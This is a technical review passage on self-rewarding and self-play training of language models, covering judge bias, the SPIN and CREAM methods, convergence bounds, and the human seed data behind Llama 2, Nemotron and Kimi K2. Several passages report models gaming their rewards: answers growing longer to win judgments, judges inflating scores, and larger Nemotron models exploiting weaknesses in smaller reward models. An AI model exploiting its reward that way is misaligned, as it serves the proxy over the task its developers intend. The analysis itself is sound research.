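With only 80 questions, the second-turn changes are too small to call a decline or an improvement. But Meta-Rewarding's gain of 0.6 points on the first turn hardly carried over to the second.

The MT-Bench score of Liang and colleagues' 72B model fell from 7.97 to 5.45 in the fourth round, with most of the loss in second turns. They attribute the drop to a lack of multi-turn data. That can't fully explain it, because the data for the first three rounds was also single-turn and each new model started from the same base model. Something else must have changed in the fourth round, perhaps in the generated answers, that made the lack of multi-turn data much more harmful.

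### When the judge's biases take over

In self-rewarding training, a model's own bias as a judge can replace the standard it was supposed to learn. When Zhou and colleagues trained Mistral 7B Instruct this way, its uncorrected win rate rose in every round, from 16.1% to 28.4%, while its answers grew from 1,549 to 2,871 characters. Corrected for length, the win rate peaked after one round and then fell. After that, the model seems to have been learning mainly to write longer answers.

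Zhou and colleagues also found that the model's judgments contradicted each other. They compared the grades it gave when prompted with the scores that CREAM uses, which depend on how far training has shifted an answer's probability. Both methods should rank the same answer higher if the judge is reliable and the training has worked. For the bread question, the prompted grades might rank the yeast advice higher while the CREAM scores rank the kneading advice higher. In all three rounds with Mistral 7B, the two methods disagreed on about half of the pairs, as would be expected by chance.

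The prompted judge was also right only about 50% of the time on RewardBench, so the 2,000 judging examples had not given Mistral 7B a usable standard for judging. "Overwritten" may be too strong a word for this model, since it had little to overwrite. The Instruct version was right about 60% of the time.

*Meta-Rewarding* measures more directly how a judge's bias toward high scores grows between rounds. When the model compared two judgments that gave the same response different scores, it chose the one with the higher score 63.0% of the time in the first round and 97.7% in the second. By then, a judgment that gave a response a 5 would almost always beat one that gave it a 3, whatever the reasons behind the scores. Training on these choices raised the average score the judge gave from 4.1 to above 4.7 out of 5.

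This inflation made answers harder to tell apart, but it didn't much reduce the judge's agreement with human rankings, which was highest after the second round. The judge had largely lost what it had learned from the seed data about how generously to score, but it kept most of its ability to pick the better answer.

Formatting can drift in the same way. Zhang and colleagues' demonstrations had taught their 72B model to divide solutions into short steps. Over three rounds, its solutions on the MATH benchmark went from 8.4 steps to 5.5, but the average step became more than 50% longer, so total length barely changed. The judge compared individual steps, so it may have favoured steps that did more.

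Some of these biases may predate the seed. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compares reward models built on Llama and Gemma and trained on the same preference data. The models differed in how highly they ranked words related to agency (roughly, personal achievement) and communion (closeness to others). More preference data narrowed the gap, but in one group of models it was still striking after more than 630,000 preferences. These were separate reward models rather than chat models prompted to judge, but a few thousand judging examples are still unlikely to remove a bias that remains after training on hundreds of thousands of preferences.

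Drift would be easier to measure if the original standard were known exactly. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) has a set-up of this kind, in which a summarizing model and a paraphrasing model train on curated, model-made data. Part of the standard for summaries is a formula for length:

$$s_{\text{len}} = \exp\left(-\frac{|L-12|}{2}\right)$$

A summary with $L = 12$ tokens scores 1, and one with 16 scores 0.14. Because a formula sets the score, researchers can check every later generation against the original standard. A few thousand human rankings define a standard much less precisely.

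### Checking the judge against earlier models

CREAM tries to limit the damage by comparing each judge with its predecessor. Both rank the same five answers, which form ten pairs. If they agree on the order of seven pairs, the consistency $C$ is 0.7. The method averages this over all prompts and trains on

$$\mathcal{L} = C \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_w, y_l) + (1-C) \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_l, y_w)$$

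The second term reverses the preference. With $C = 0.7$, the model learns to favour the winner with 70% confidence instead of near certainty, so a doubtful judgment does less harm.

Successive Llama 3 judges agreed on only 39% of pairs after the first round of ordinary self-rewarding and 46% after the second, compared with 73% and 92% with CREAM. Judges that share a bias can agree and still be wrong, but CREAM's performance fell by only about a point after its peak.

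In the first round, however, Wang, He and colleagues report an average consistency of 0.39, which would give the reversed preferences more weight than the original ones. The model still improved, so the first judge's preferences may have contributed little to that early gain.

Zhou and colleagues instead compare the two scoring methods within one model. They penalize disagreement and train only on pairs where both methods score the same answer higher. Mistral 7B's length-controlled win rate then rose in every round, from 10.8% to 24.9%, but its answers still doubled in length.

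*Temporal Self-Rewarding* addresses the shrinking difference in quality between winning and losing answers. As a model improves, its worst answers improve too, and over the ordinary run the difference fell to a ninth of its original size. When the two answers are similar, their opposing effects on the model during DPO nearly cancel. The researchers therefore kept using the first model, trained only on the seed, to generate losing answers in later rounds. This change alone raised the win rate after four rounds from 19.9% to 25.7%. Adding winning answers from a temporary, further-trained model raised it to 27.9% in two rounds.

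Every round of the temporal version therefore uses the seed-trained model as an example of what to avoid. The same experiments include SPIN, with reference answers as the target in every round. SPIN's gains had shrunk in its original test, and here its win rate went from 8.7% to 5.6%, 7.1%, 5.0% and finally 8.9%. The researchers call the reference answers human data, but the answers were a mix of Open Assistant replies and model-written answers from UltraFeedback. Reusing them in every round maintained their influence but did not make the model much better.

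## Mathematical results on how fast the starting point fades

Measured runs are noisy and rarely last more than five or six rounds, whereas a proof can cover any number of rounds of an idealized loop. Chen and colleagues analysed SPIN this way, and *Why Self-Rewarding Works* analyses a simplified form of self-rewarding. In both analyses, the influence of a poor starting model shrinks quickly from round to round. As that influence fades, a SPIN model moves towards the demonstrations, while the self-rewarding model in this analysis is guided only by its own probabilities.

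### SPIN's exact update

Chen and colleagues add a converse to their proof that a model matching the demonstrations is already at the minimum of the SPIN loss. If the model doesn't match them, there is some value of $\lambda$, the constant that ties each model to its predecessor, for which it can still lower the loss. The proof compares the current model with one that matches the demonstrations exactly. At $\lambda = 0$ the two have the same loss. As $\lambda$ rises from zero, the matching model's loss falls at first while the current model's stays constant, so for a small enough positive $\lambda$ the current model is not at the minimum. The proof assumes that some setting of the model's parameters reproduces the demonstrations' distribution, which nobody can check for a real model.

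With the logistic loss, they obtain a formula for the whole step. If training finds the exact minimum, the next model is

$$p_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto p_t(y \mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)}{p_t(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

where $p_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution of the demonstrations and $\propto$ means that the results are rescaled to sum to 1. Answers that the model gives too rarely become more likely, and answers that it gives too often become less likely.

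Suppose 80% of the demonstrations answer the bread question with the yeast advice and the rest with the kneading advice, and the model starts at 50% for each. With $\lambda = 2$, the update multiplies each probability by the square root of the ratio of the target probability to the current one. This gives $0.5 \times \sqrt{0.8/0.5} = 0.632$ for the yeast advice and $0.5 \times \sqrt{0.2/0.5} = 0.316$ for the kneading advice. After rescaling so the two sum to 1, the yeast advice has a probability of 0.667. The next two rounds bring it to 0.739 and 0.771.

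Applying the formula repeatedly gives the model after $t$ rounds in one step:

$$p_t \propto p_0^{\,w_t} \; p_{\text{data}}^{\,1-w_t}, \qquad w_t = \left(1 - \frac{1}{\lambda}\right)^t$$

Here $w_t$ is the weight on the starting model, and the remaining weight is on the demonstrations. With $\lambda = 2$, the starting model's weight is 1/2 after one round, 1/4 after two and 1/8 after three. Two SPIN runs that use the same demonstrations would therefore converge even if their starting models differed, while runs that share a starting model but use different demonstrations would move apart until each matched its own set.

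The formula is a poor guide to the speed of real training. At $\lambda = 1$ an exact update reaches the target in one round, and at lower values it overshoots. Below 0.5, each overshoot is larger than the last. Chen and colleagues used 0.1 for their first three rounds. With exact updates, that would take the yeast advice in the example from 50% to 99.9999% in one round and to almost nothing in the next. Their model didn't swing like this, so training must have stopped far short of the exact minimum, which isn't surprising after two passes through the data with a small learning rate. In the last round they used $\lambda = 5$, where even an exact update would close only a fifth of the gap in log odds.

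The formula also treats the demonstrations as a full distribution over answers, whereas a dataset usually has one answer per prompt. A model that matched such a dataset perfectly would have memorized it. Still, SPIN's measured gains shrank from round to round, as the formula predicts.

### A bound for self-rewarding models

In *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, human data can affect only the starting model $\pi_0$. The analysis measures how poor that model is by its condition number:

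$$\kappa_0 = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{1}{\pi_0(y_0^*(x) \mid x)}\right]$$

Here $y_0^*(x)$ is the complete answer to which the starting model assigns the highest probability for prompt $x$, and the average is over prompts. For example, $\kappa_0$ is 2 if the model gives that answer half the time, and 10,000 if the model gives it once in 10,000 tries.

Long answers make $\kappa_0$ very large. If every token of the most likely answer has a probability of 0.9, $\kappa_0$ is about 10,000 for an answer of 87 tokens and about $10^{23}$ for one of 500 tokens.

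A single round may not be able to repair such a start. The paper counts a prompt as a failure if the new model $\pi_1$ gives its own likeliest answer a probability of at most 1/2. For any self-rewarding algorithm that uses $n$ samples, there is a hard case in which the failure rate is at least roughly

$$\left(\frac{\kappa_0 \log|\Pi|}{n}\right)^{1/2}$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of models that training can choose from. When $\kappa_0 \log|\Pi|$ is about as large as $n$, the failure rate stays well above zero however clever the algorithm is. This is a worst-case result, built on prompts that mostly carry no useful information, so it doesn't show that ordinary models fail this often.

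The main theorem covers $T$ rounds with $n$ samples in each. With high probability, the share of prompts on which the final model gives its likeliest answer a probability of $1-\delta$ or less is at most about

$$\frac{A + B_T}{\gamma\delta\sqrt{n}}, \qquad A = c^{-1/2}, \qquad B_T = \sqrt{\kappa_0}\,\left(1+\sqrt{nc}\right)^{-(T-1)/2}$$

The factor $1/(\gamma\delta\sqrt{n})$ depends little on the starting model. Quadrupling the sample size $n$ halves it. It is larger when $\delta$ is small, because the test is then stricter. It is also larger when the margin $\gamma$, the smallest gap in log-probability between a model's most likely answer and its second most likely, is small, because it is hard to tell from a limited sample which of two nearly tied answers is more likely.

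The permanent term $A$ depends on $c$, the lowest probability that a model in the series gives to its likeliest answer. The starting term $B_T$ contains $\kappa_0$ and shrinks with every round. For $n = 10{,}000$, $c = 0.25$ and $\kappa_0 = 10{,}000$, leaving out constants and logarithms, the terms are:

| Rounds | Starting term | Permanent term |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 2 |
| 2 | 14 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
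| 4 | 0.3 | 2 |

By the third round, the starting term is no larger than the permanent one. Even with a $\kappa_0$ of $10^{23}$, the starting term would fall to that level in about 14 rounds.

The starting point fades quickly because the bound on each model's condition number contains the square root of the previous model's condition number. If the starting condition number is 100 times larger, that term is only 10 times larger after one round and about 3 times larger after two.

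### How much the assumptions already contain

The theorem assumes that training can reach the ideal next model and that the margin is positive. Both assumptions are common in this kind of theory, but the minimum confidence $c$ is more problematic.

The paper defines $c$ over all models in the series, including the starting one. If $c$ is 0.25, the starting model gives its most likely answer at least a quarter of the time on every prompt, so $\kappa_0$ is at most 4. The starting term is then at most 2 in the first round and never dominates. Read literally, the theorem doesn't apply to the badly prepared models whose recovery it is supposed to explain.

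The figures in the table make sense only under a looser reading, in which $c$ applies only from the first trained model onwards. But then the assumption alone forces the condition number down to 4 or less after one round, whatever its starting value, so most of the recovery is assumed rather than proved. One lemma also requires a probability of at least $c$ for *every* possible answer, which with $c = 0.25$ would allow at most four answers. This looks like a mistake, since the argument seems to need the condition only for the most likely answer.

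The omitted logarithms are also large. A model with 7 billion parameters, stored in 16 bits each, has so many possible settings that $\log|\Pi|$ is about 78 billion, far more than the 10,000 samples. Counting every setting is a very crude way to measure a model's flexibility, and the researchers also prove a version for linear softmax models, a much simpler class, that uses the number of features instead. They say that extending the guarantees to full Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, is an open problem.

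### The likeliest answer stays the same

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* defines the reward for an answer as the current model's confidence in it, measured by the log-probability $\log \pi_t(y \mid x)$. Its theorem therefore does not include a judge trained on human rankings.

With this reward, one can work out an exact update from the paper's loss. For two answers $y$ and $y'$, the loss is zero when

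$$\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y' \mid x)}{\pi_t(y' \mid x)}\right] = \log \pi_t(y \mid x) - \log \pi_t(y' \mid x)$$

Moving the terms with $\pi_t$ to the right-hand side gives

$$\log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{t+1}(y' \mid x)} = \left(1+\frac{1}{\beta}\right)\log\frac{\pi_t(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y' \mid x)}$$

and therefore

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

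The appendix gives this formula only for the first round. The extension to every later round is derived from the loss and is not a theorem in the paper. The preprint is also inconsistent, because its equation (2) has $\beta^{-1}$ where the loss and the appendix have $\beta$. Using $\beta^{-1}$ would make the exponent $1+\beta$, but the conclusion would be the same. Raising probabilities to a power above 1 never changes their order, so the most likely answer remains the most likely in every round.

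Suppose a model gives the kneading advice 50% of the time, the yeast advice 30% and "Try a different recipe" 20%. With $\beta = 1$, each exact update squares the probabilities and rescales them:

| Answer | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kneading advice | 50% | 65.8% | 86.6% |
| Yeast advice | 30% | 23.7% | 11.2% |
| "Try a different recipe" | 20% | 10.5% | 2.2% |
| Condition number | 2.00 | 1.52 | 1.16 |

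The condition number improves towards its ideal value of 1, which would count as success under the theorem. But the yeast advice, which volunteers preferred, has lost almost two thirds of its share. The model has become more confident in the answer that happened to be most probable at the start.

This matters for a one-time seed. Suppose a model trained on one seed gives the yeast advice 60% of the time and the kneading advice 40%, while the same base model trained on another seed does the reverse. The two models start 20 percentage points apart on the yeast advice, and with $\beta = 1$ they are 38 points apart after one exact round and 67 after two. The measure $R_t$, from the discussion of what a proper test would compare, is then 335%. The loop has amplified the effect of the seed, even though both models' condition numbers have improved.

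The theorem requires a much smaller $\beta$, at most about $1/\sqrt{n}$. For 10,000 samples this is 0.01, which makes the exponent 101. An answer that was twice as likely as the runner-up becomes $2^{101}$ times as likely after a single exact update. With perfect training, one round would be enough to settle on the answer that was most likely at the start, so the later rounds in the theorem serve to reduce errors from limited samples.

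Those errors could make a model switch to a different answer, but the proof suggests that this is uncommon when the bound is tight. To show that a new model is confident in its own most likely answer, the proof first bounds how often the model gives too little probability to its *predecessor's* most likely answer. If that answer has more than half of the probability, it is also the new model's most likely answer.

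### Sharpening a single time

In an earlier paper, *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) studied a single round of self-training. They called its effect sharpening, meaning that training shifts probability towards the answers in which the model is already most certain. Their measure of difficulty, the coverage coefficient, is the same quantity as $\kappa_0$, and solving their lower bound for the failure rate gives the same square-root form. But they define success by the base model's most likely answer, so keeping that answer is the explicit goal.

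They also point out that self-training can't create information that the model doesn't have. How can it improve the answers, then?

Part of the explanation is that a model may fail to produce its most likely answer, because it writes one token at a time and the most likely first token may not begin the most likely complete answer. Suppose a model opens with "Knead" 60% of the time and then splits evenly between two continuations, so each of these answers has a probability of 30%. The other 40% of the time, it gives a single version of the yeast advice. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token, starts with "Knead" and ends on a 30% answer. With $\beta = 1$, the probability of the yeast advice rises to 47% after one exact update and 61% after two. After the second update, greedy decoding switches to the yeast advice, which was the model's most likely answer from the start.

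The threshold of 1/2 matters because once a complete answer has more than half of the probability, greedy decoding always finds it.

Huang, Block and colleagues tested whether a model's most likely answers are also good ones. Across seven models and six tasks, they sampled 50 answers and kept the one with the highest probability, which often beat greedy decoding. For Phi-3.5-Mini on competition mathematics, correct answers were noticeably more probable than wrong ones. The researchers then trained some of the models on answers selected this way and again saw clear gains.

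The supervised fine-tuning version samples $N$ answers per prompt and trains on the most probable one. The required $N$ grows in proportion to the coverage coefficient. With a coefficient of 10,000 and a tolerated failure rate of 10%, $N$ would be about 100,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. This version doesn't need the best answer to lead by a margin, because even a slightly more probable answer is chosen once it is in the sample. The DPO-style version does need a margin, because a near tie gives it almost no reward for choosing correctly. The paper also shows that, for some model classes, reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual answers can work with much less coverage.

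### Experiments with confidence as the reward

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, obtained a similar result for majority voting, where the model's most common answer counts as correct. They prove that the probability of the initial majority answer rises towards 1 at a geometric rate. Their proof assumes that the majority answer never changes. They support this assumption with measurements, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

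Their experiments on single problems are more informative. They trained the small base model Qwen3-1.7B on each of 25 mathematics problems separately, for 100 passes, with a reward based on the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. This is close to the reward in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*. On 22 of the problems, training only increased the model's confidence in its initial answer, whether right or wrong. The greedy answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one.

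In both corrected cases, greedy decoding initially gave a wrong answer, but the sample with the highest reward was usually right. As expected from the "Knead" example, the model's most confident answer was already correct, and training made greedy decoding produce it.

Real models also share parameters across prompts, which the exact update doesn't account for. He and colleagues trained the model separately on each of six problems where its most confident answers were mostly wrong. Each time, two other problems it hadn't trained on went from wrong to right. Raising confidence on one prompt can apparently also raise it on another where it favors the right answer, so a bad starting preference on one prompt doesn't necessarily harm the results on others.

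On a larger set of about 17,000 problems, training by majority vote at first kept up with training on the correct answers. Then accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. Tuning delayed the collapse, but even the most stable settings failed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data. The model's confidence kept growing, as the theory predicts, even though more of its answers were wrong.

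According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), this kind of reward helps only if the base model already gives good solutions a useful share of the probability and its confidence correlates with correctness on the tasks in question. A human seed could improve both before the loop starts, but none of these experiments varies the human seed data.

### What a taught judge would change

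The analysis by He and colleagues explicitly excludes general self-rewarding methods such as Yuan and colleagues'. This exclusion is reasonable because a trained judge can disagree with the model's first choice.

As in SPIN's derivation, a fixed score $r$ multiplies an answer's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ in each round, before rescaling. Suppose the judge gives the yeast advice a 4, the kneading advice a 3 and "Try a different recipe" a 1. From the same start of 30%, 50% and 20%, with $\beta = 1$, the yeast advice rises to 61% after one round and 81% after two. The starting preference for kneading fades here, and the judge's preference replaces it. If human rankings taught the judge to prefer the yeast advice, the influence of those rankings grows with every round, even though the model never trains on them again.

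A real self-rewarding model falls somewhere between these two cases. Each round of training also changes how the model grades. If its grading stays close to what the model learned from the rankings, the loop should behave more like the example with fixed scores. If its grades drift towards whatever the model already finds likely, the loop becomes more like the one in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, and the first choice stays. Neither theorem predicts whether the grades will drift.

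## Human data that the seed counts leave out

The starting model is a given in the proofs. In a real pipeline, the starting model, the prompt writer and the judge have all had earlier training, and published seed sizes rarely include the human work behind it. Self-rewarding models are a good case to check because their stated seed is only 3,200 demonstrations and 1,630 judging examples.

### Who wrote the questions

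The self-rewarding model wrote and graded its own answers, but to save time, Yuan and colleagues had Llama 2 Chat 70B write a fixed pool of new prompts in advance. Meta's report on that model, *Llama 2* (2023), lists 27,540 human-written demonstrations and 1,418,091 human comparisons. For each comparison, an annotator wrote a prompt and then chose between two model answers. Meta also sampled from public collections that hold another 1.5 million comparisons.

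Llama 2 Chat, which wrote prompts used to train M3, had itself learned from more than a million human annotations, about 300 times as many as the few thousand in M3's stated seed. M3 outscored Llama 2 Chat on AlpacaEval 2.0, but because M3 trained on those prompts, the result doesn't show what a few thousand annotations can achieve alone.

Llama 2 Chat's role in this was limited. In supervised fine-tuning, Meta computed the loss only on the answers, so the model was not trained to reproduce its annotators' prompts. It mostly learned to follow instructions, and here the instruction was to write another prompt. It also supplied none of the answers or scores in the loop. In their leaderboard table, Yuan and colleagues mark models whose training targets are proprietary or distilled from stronger models, but not the self-rewarding models. That is correct if "targets" means answers and scores,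 but a reader could easily conclude that no other chat model took part.

Claude 2, an Anthropic chat model, had a smaller role in helping the researchers decide when to stop DPO. They saved a checkpoint every 200 steps, and Claude 2 compared each checkpoint's answers to 253 validation prompts with those of the previous checkpoint. At 16 pairs per step, one pass through the first round's 3,964 pairs takes about 248 steps, so Claude 2's verdicts settled only one or two decisions per pass. They added very little information but determined which version of the model went on to the next round.

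### The 30-prompt check

Yuan and colleagues also tested whether the trained models could have written the prompts themselves. They built 30 test prompts with seed instructions as examples and gave them to M1, M2 and M3. On manual inspection, every model had produced new instructions in all 30 cases. M2 and M3 tended to write a few instructions, add a separator and then start answering them, so a pipeline might have to cut off the extra text.

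This suggests that Llama 2 Chat was a convenience, as do Self-Instruct and Liang and colleagues' runs, where the models wrote their own tasks.

Even with 30 successes out of 30, the true failure rate could be almost 10%. More importantly, inspecting 30 outputs can't show how varied or difficult a pool of 20,000 would be. Yuan and colleagues also didn't train a model on these instructions, and Nguyen and colleagues found that the source of the instructions can matter a good deal. The model's habit of answering its own instructions appeared only after self-training, so a longer loop might make it a worse prompt writer. The self-rewarding method could probably work without a chat model's prompts, but nobody knows whether M3 would have scored as well.

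### Starting from a model that is already tuned

Later methods often begin with far more human data than Yuan and colleagues' base model had. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* starts from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and reuses the 20,000 prompts from Llama 2 Chat. The paper reports using no human data beyond this starting model, apart from the judging examples. That is accurate, but the starting model was itself trained on a lot of human data. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta collected new preference annotations and demonstrations in every cycle of Llama 3's training. Some of these annotations included an edited answer ranked above both of the model's own. Before the experiment began, the chat model's win rate was already more than half of what it eventually reached.

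The paper also compares its result with SPPO, a similar loop whose separate reward model was trained on a large set of human and GPT-4 data. SPPO reached 38.8%, slightly below Meta-Rewarding's 39.4%. Since both methods started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the result suggests that a model's own judging can replace an external judge, but it is little evidence of how much human data the whole process needs.

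The table sets the stated seeds of the main pipelines against what else went into them.

| Pipeline | Stated seed | Other human or stronger-model input |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct | 175 tasks | Hand-written prompts and filters |
| Alpaca | 175 tasks | text-davinci-003 wrote all the generated data |
| Instruction backtranslation (Humpback) | 3,200 demonstrations | 41,821 selected web passages as answers; a hand-written grading scale |
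| Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) | 50,000 demonstrations | OpenAI models wrote most or all of the answers; the starting model had already trained on 200,000 such dialogues |
| Self-rewarding | 3,200 demonstrations and 1,630 judging examples | Llama 2 Chat 70B wrote the new prompts; Claude 2 helped decide when to stop; a hand-written grading scale |
| Process-based self-rewarding | Almost 29,000 worked solutions and about 4,200 judging examples | Human labels for solution steps; o1 wrote the judgments; the starting models already specialized in mathematics |
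| Meta-Rewarding | 1,630 judging examples | Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the starting model; 20,000 prompts from Llama 2 Chat 70B |

The grading scale is only a few sentences long, but its wording affected the self-rewarding judge more than the human rankings did. Humpback's web passages, by contrast, contain a great deal of human writing, but nobody wrote it for training.

Every language model learned from human text in pretraining, so counting all human data would make seed size meaningless. A more useful test is whether someone with only the base model, ordinary web text and the stated seed could repeat the run. Self-Instruct and Humpback pass. Self-rewarding fails as published, though it might pass if a different model wrote the prompts. Alpaca and Meta-Rewarding fail because their methods depend on more than those three inputs.

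A figure such as 3,200 therefore includes only the human data that the researchers added. That is the relevant figure for a developer who can download a good chat model, since others have already collected the rest of the data, but it doesn't measure how few human examples can turn a base model into an assistant.

### Human data behind Llama 2 Chat

Technical reports on released models can show what human data a developer used, but not how much was necessary, unless the developer also trained a version with less. Finding out how much is necessary takes a controlled experiment, such as the one in *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026), which spent equal sums on human and synthetic preference data.

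Even so, developers' decisions about when to stop collecting data are informative. Meta stopped at 27,540 demonstrations for Llama 2 Chat because it found that tens of thousands were enough for good results. It had also set aside millions of examples from outside datasets in favor of fewer, better ones from its own vendors. The researchers examined 180 examples and found that the fine-tuned model's answers were often as good as the annotators', so they concluded that annotators could move from writing answers to comparing them.

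Additional human comparisons, by contrast, kept improving Meta's reward models. Meta tracked the models' accuracy as the weekly batches came in, and it was still rising after more than a million comparisons.

Meta also kept collecting those comparisons, with annotators judging answers from the newest versions of the model, because a reward model can quickly lose accuracy when the answers it scores change. The judge in Yuan and colleagues' experiment received no new human rankings, yet after two rounds it agreed with people at least as well as before. These findings are compatible, because Meta's reward models were separate from the chat model and could fall behind it, whereas a self-rewarding judge changes along with the model it grades. Meta also went through five successive versions of its chat model, which gave the answers more time to change.

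### NVIDIA's 20,000 annotations

*Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) reports that NVIDIA used about 20,000 human-annotated examples. Half were demonstrations, and the other half came from HelpSteer2, a dataset with ratings for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. NVIDIA's synthetic data pipeline generated more than 98% of the data for supervised fine-tuning and preference training.

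That percentage is a poor guide to how much the human data mattered. The largest training sets contained about 800,000 coding examples, 200,000 general ones and 300,000 preference pairs, and 20,000 is about 1.5% of that total. Without the coding examples it would be 4%, though the amount of human work would be the same.

NVIDIA used the 10,000 HelpSteer2 examples to train a reward model, which filtered the generated dialogues and picked the better answer in most of the preference pairs. NVIDIA had first used a prompted language model as the judge. On hard chat comparisons, that judge was right 54% of the time, little better than guessing, while the reward model was right 87% of the time. This is some evidence that the ratings were useful, although the reward model also had the advantage of starting from NVIDIA's own 340-billion-parameter base model.

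The 20,000 examples leave out a good deal:

- Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, another company's chat model, wrote synthetic prompts and generated the first round of training data. A Nemotron model trained on that data then generated the second.
- Some prompts came from real conversations in two public collections, LMSYS-Chat-1M and ShareGPT. The LMSYS prompts were apparently harder than the synthetic ones, since Mixtral's answers to them received lower helpfulness scores.
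- The training mix also included existing human-labelled data, such as PRM800K's labels for mathematical steps.
- People wrote the examples that a model imitated when inventing requests it should decline, such as tasks that need internet access.

The last of these uses a seed the way Self-Instruct does, on a small scale. NVIDIA also based the coding data on that method, starting from what it calls a limited number of high-quality seeds and using a language model to check each new problem and solution.

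### Kimi K2's critic

Among these released models, Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is closest to the self-rewarding design. For tasks such as creative writing, where a program can't check the result, the model writes several answers and then acts as a critic, comparing them in pairs. According to *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), Moonshot first taught the critic to judge during supervised fine-tuning, using a mixture of public and in-house preference datasets. The report's description of this step doesn't include the size of these datasets, so we can't tell from it whether a few thousand examples would be enough.

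To keep the critic reliable, Moonshot has it compare answers against written criteria, some of which the company's data team wrote for particular kinds of instruction. The critic also keeps training on problems whose answers can be checked. Moonshot uses the preference data only once, as a seed, but the critic uses the criteria in every comparison.

Moonshot argues that practice on checkable problems improves the critic's judgment elsewhere. This is plausible for some qualities, such as consistency. A critic trained to detect wrong answers in mathematics may also detect contradictions in advice about dense bread. But it is harder to see how that training would help it judge whether a beginner wants two sentences or two pages.

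Moonshot also had people write a seed set of unsafe requests covering risks such as violence and fraud, and an attacking model repeatedly rewrote them into more devious versions. For ordinary fine-tuning, an earlier Kimi model and several specialist models wrote candidate answers, and other models or people judged them.

### Old rankings and new teachers

NVIDIA was still using the human preferences in HelpSteer2 when the dataset was more than a year old. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a reward model trained on 82,000 preference pairs. HelpSteer2 supplied 10,000 of them, and its successor, HelpSteer3, supplied 36,000 after NVIDIA dropped those rated as ties. The rest included pairs in which a stronger model wrote a deliberately bad answer and a weaker one wrote the good answer, so that the reward model couldn't simply favour the stronger model's answers.

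*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) trains its judge on HelpSteer3, on part of a collection of 140,000 human preferences from Chatbot Arena, and on synthetic safety data. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses the same mixture. The same human judgments can therefore help train several models, and counting them again for each model would overstate the human work involved.

But *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that larger chat models increasingly exploited the weaknesses of smaller reward models, so NVIDIA trained a new judge on top of Ultra itself, with more data. As in Meta's experience with Llama 2, a judge that was good enough for one model may not be good enough for its successor.

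Ultra's chat data starts from real user prompts, as Yuan and colleagues had recommended for a real system. GLM-5, a model from another Chinese company, wrote several answers to each prompt, and an NVIDIA judge chose the best. GLM-5 then played the user to continue the conversation, following human-written strategies such as challenging an assumption or asking for clarification.

For reasoning, the seeds are problems. To train one specialist model, whose skills Ultra then learned, NVIDIA started with 95,164 math problems. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved them repeatedly, and a judge model kept 545,431 solutions that matched the reference answers, about 6 per problem. Another 5,751 problems from a math forum yielded 82,737 examples of writing and checking proofs, about 14 per problem.

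Four months later, NVIDIA reused Ultra's reasoning problems but had Kimi K3 write new solutions for mathematics and science, according to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026). Ultra's performance had largely levelled off after one pass through the data with DeepSeek's solutions, whereas Nemotron 3.5 Super kept improving over several passes with Kimi K3's. NVIDIA suspects that Kimi K3's reasoning is denser, so a smaller model needs more time to absorb it. This isn't a controlled comparison, because the student models differed as well as the teachers, but it resembles the case of Self-Instruct's 175 tasks, which gave very different results when researchers changed the model that wrote the answers.

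Using outside teacher models also makes the human contribution almost impossible to total. A full count for Nemotron 3.5 Super would have to include the annotations used to train Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, which all generated solutions for it, as well as the annotations used to train any models that served as teachers for those three.
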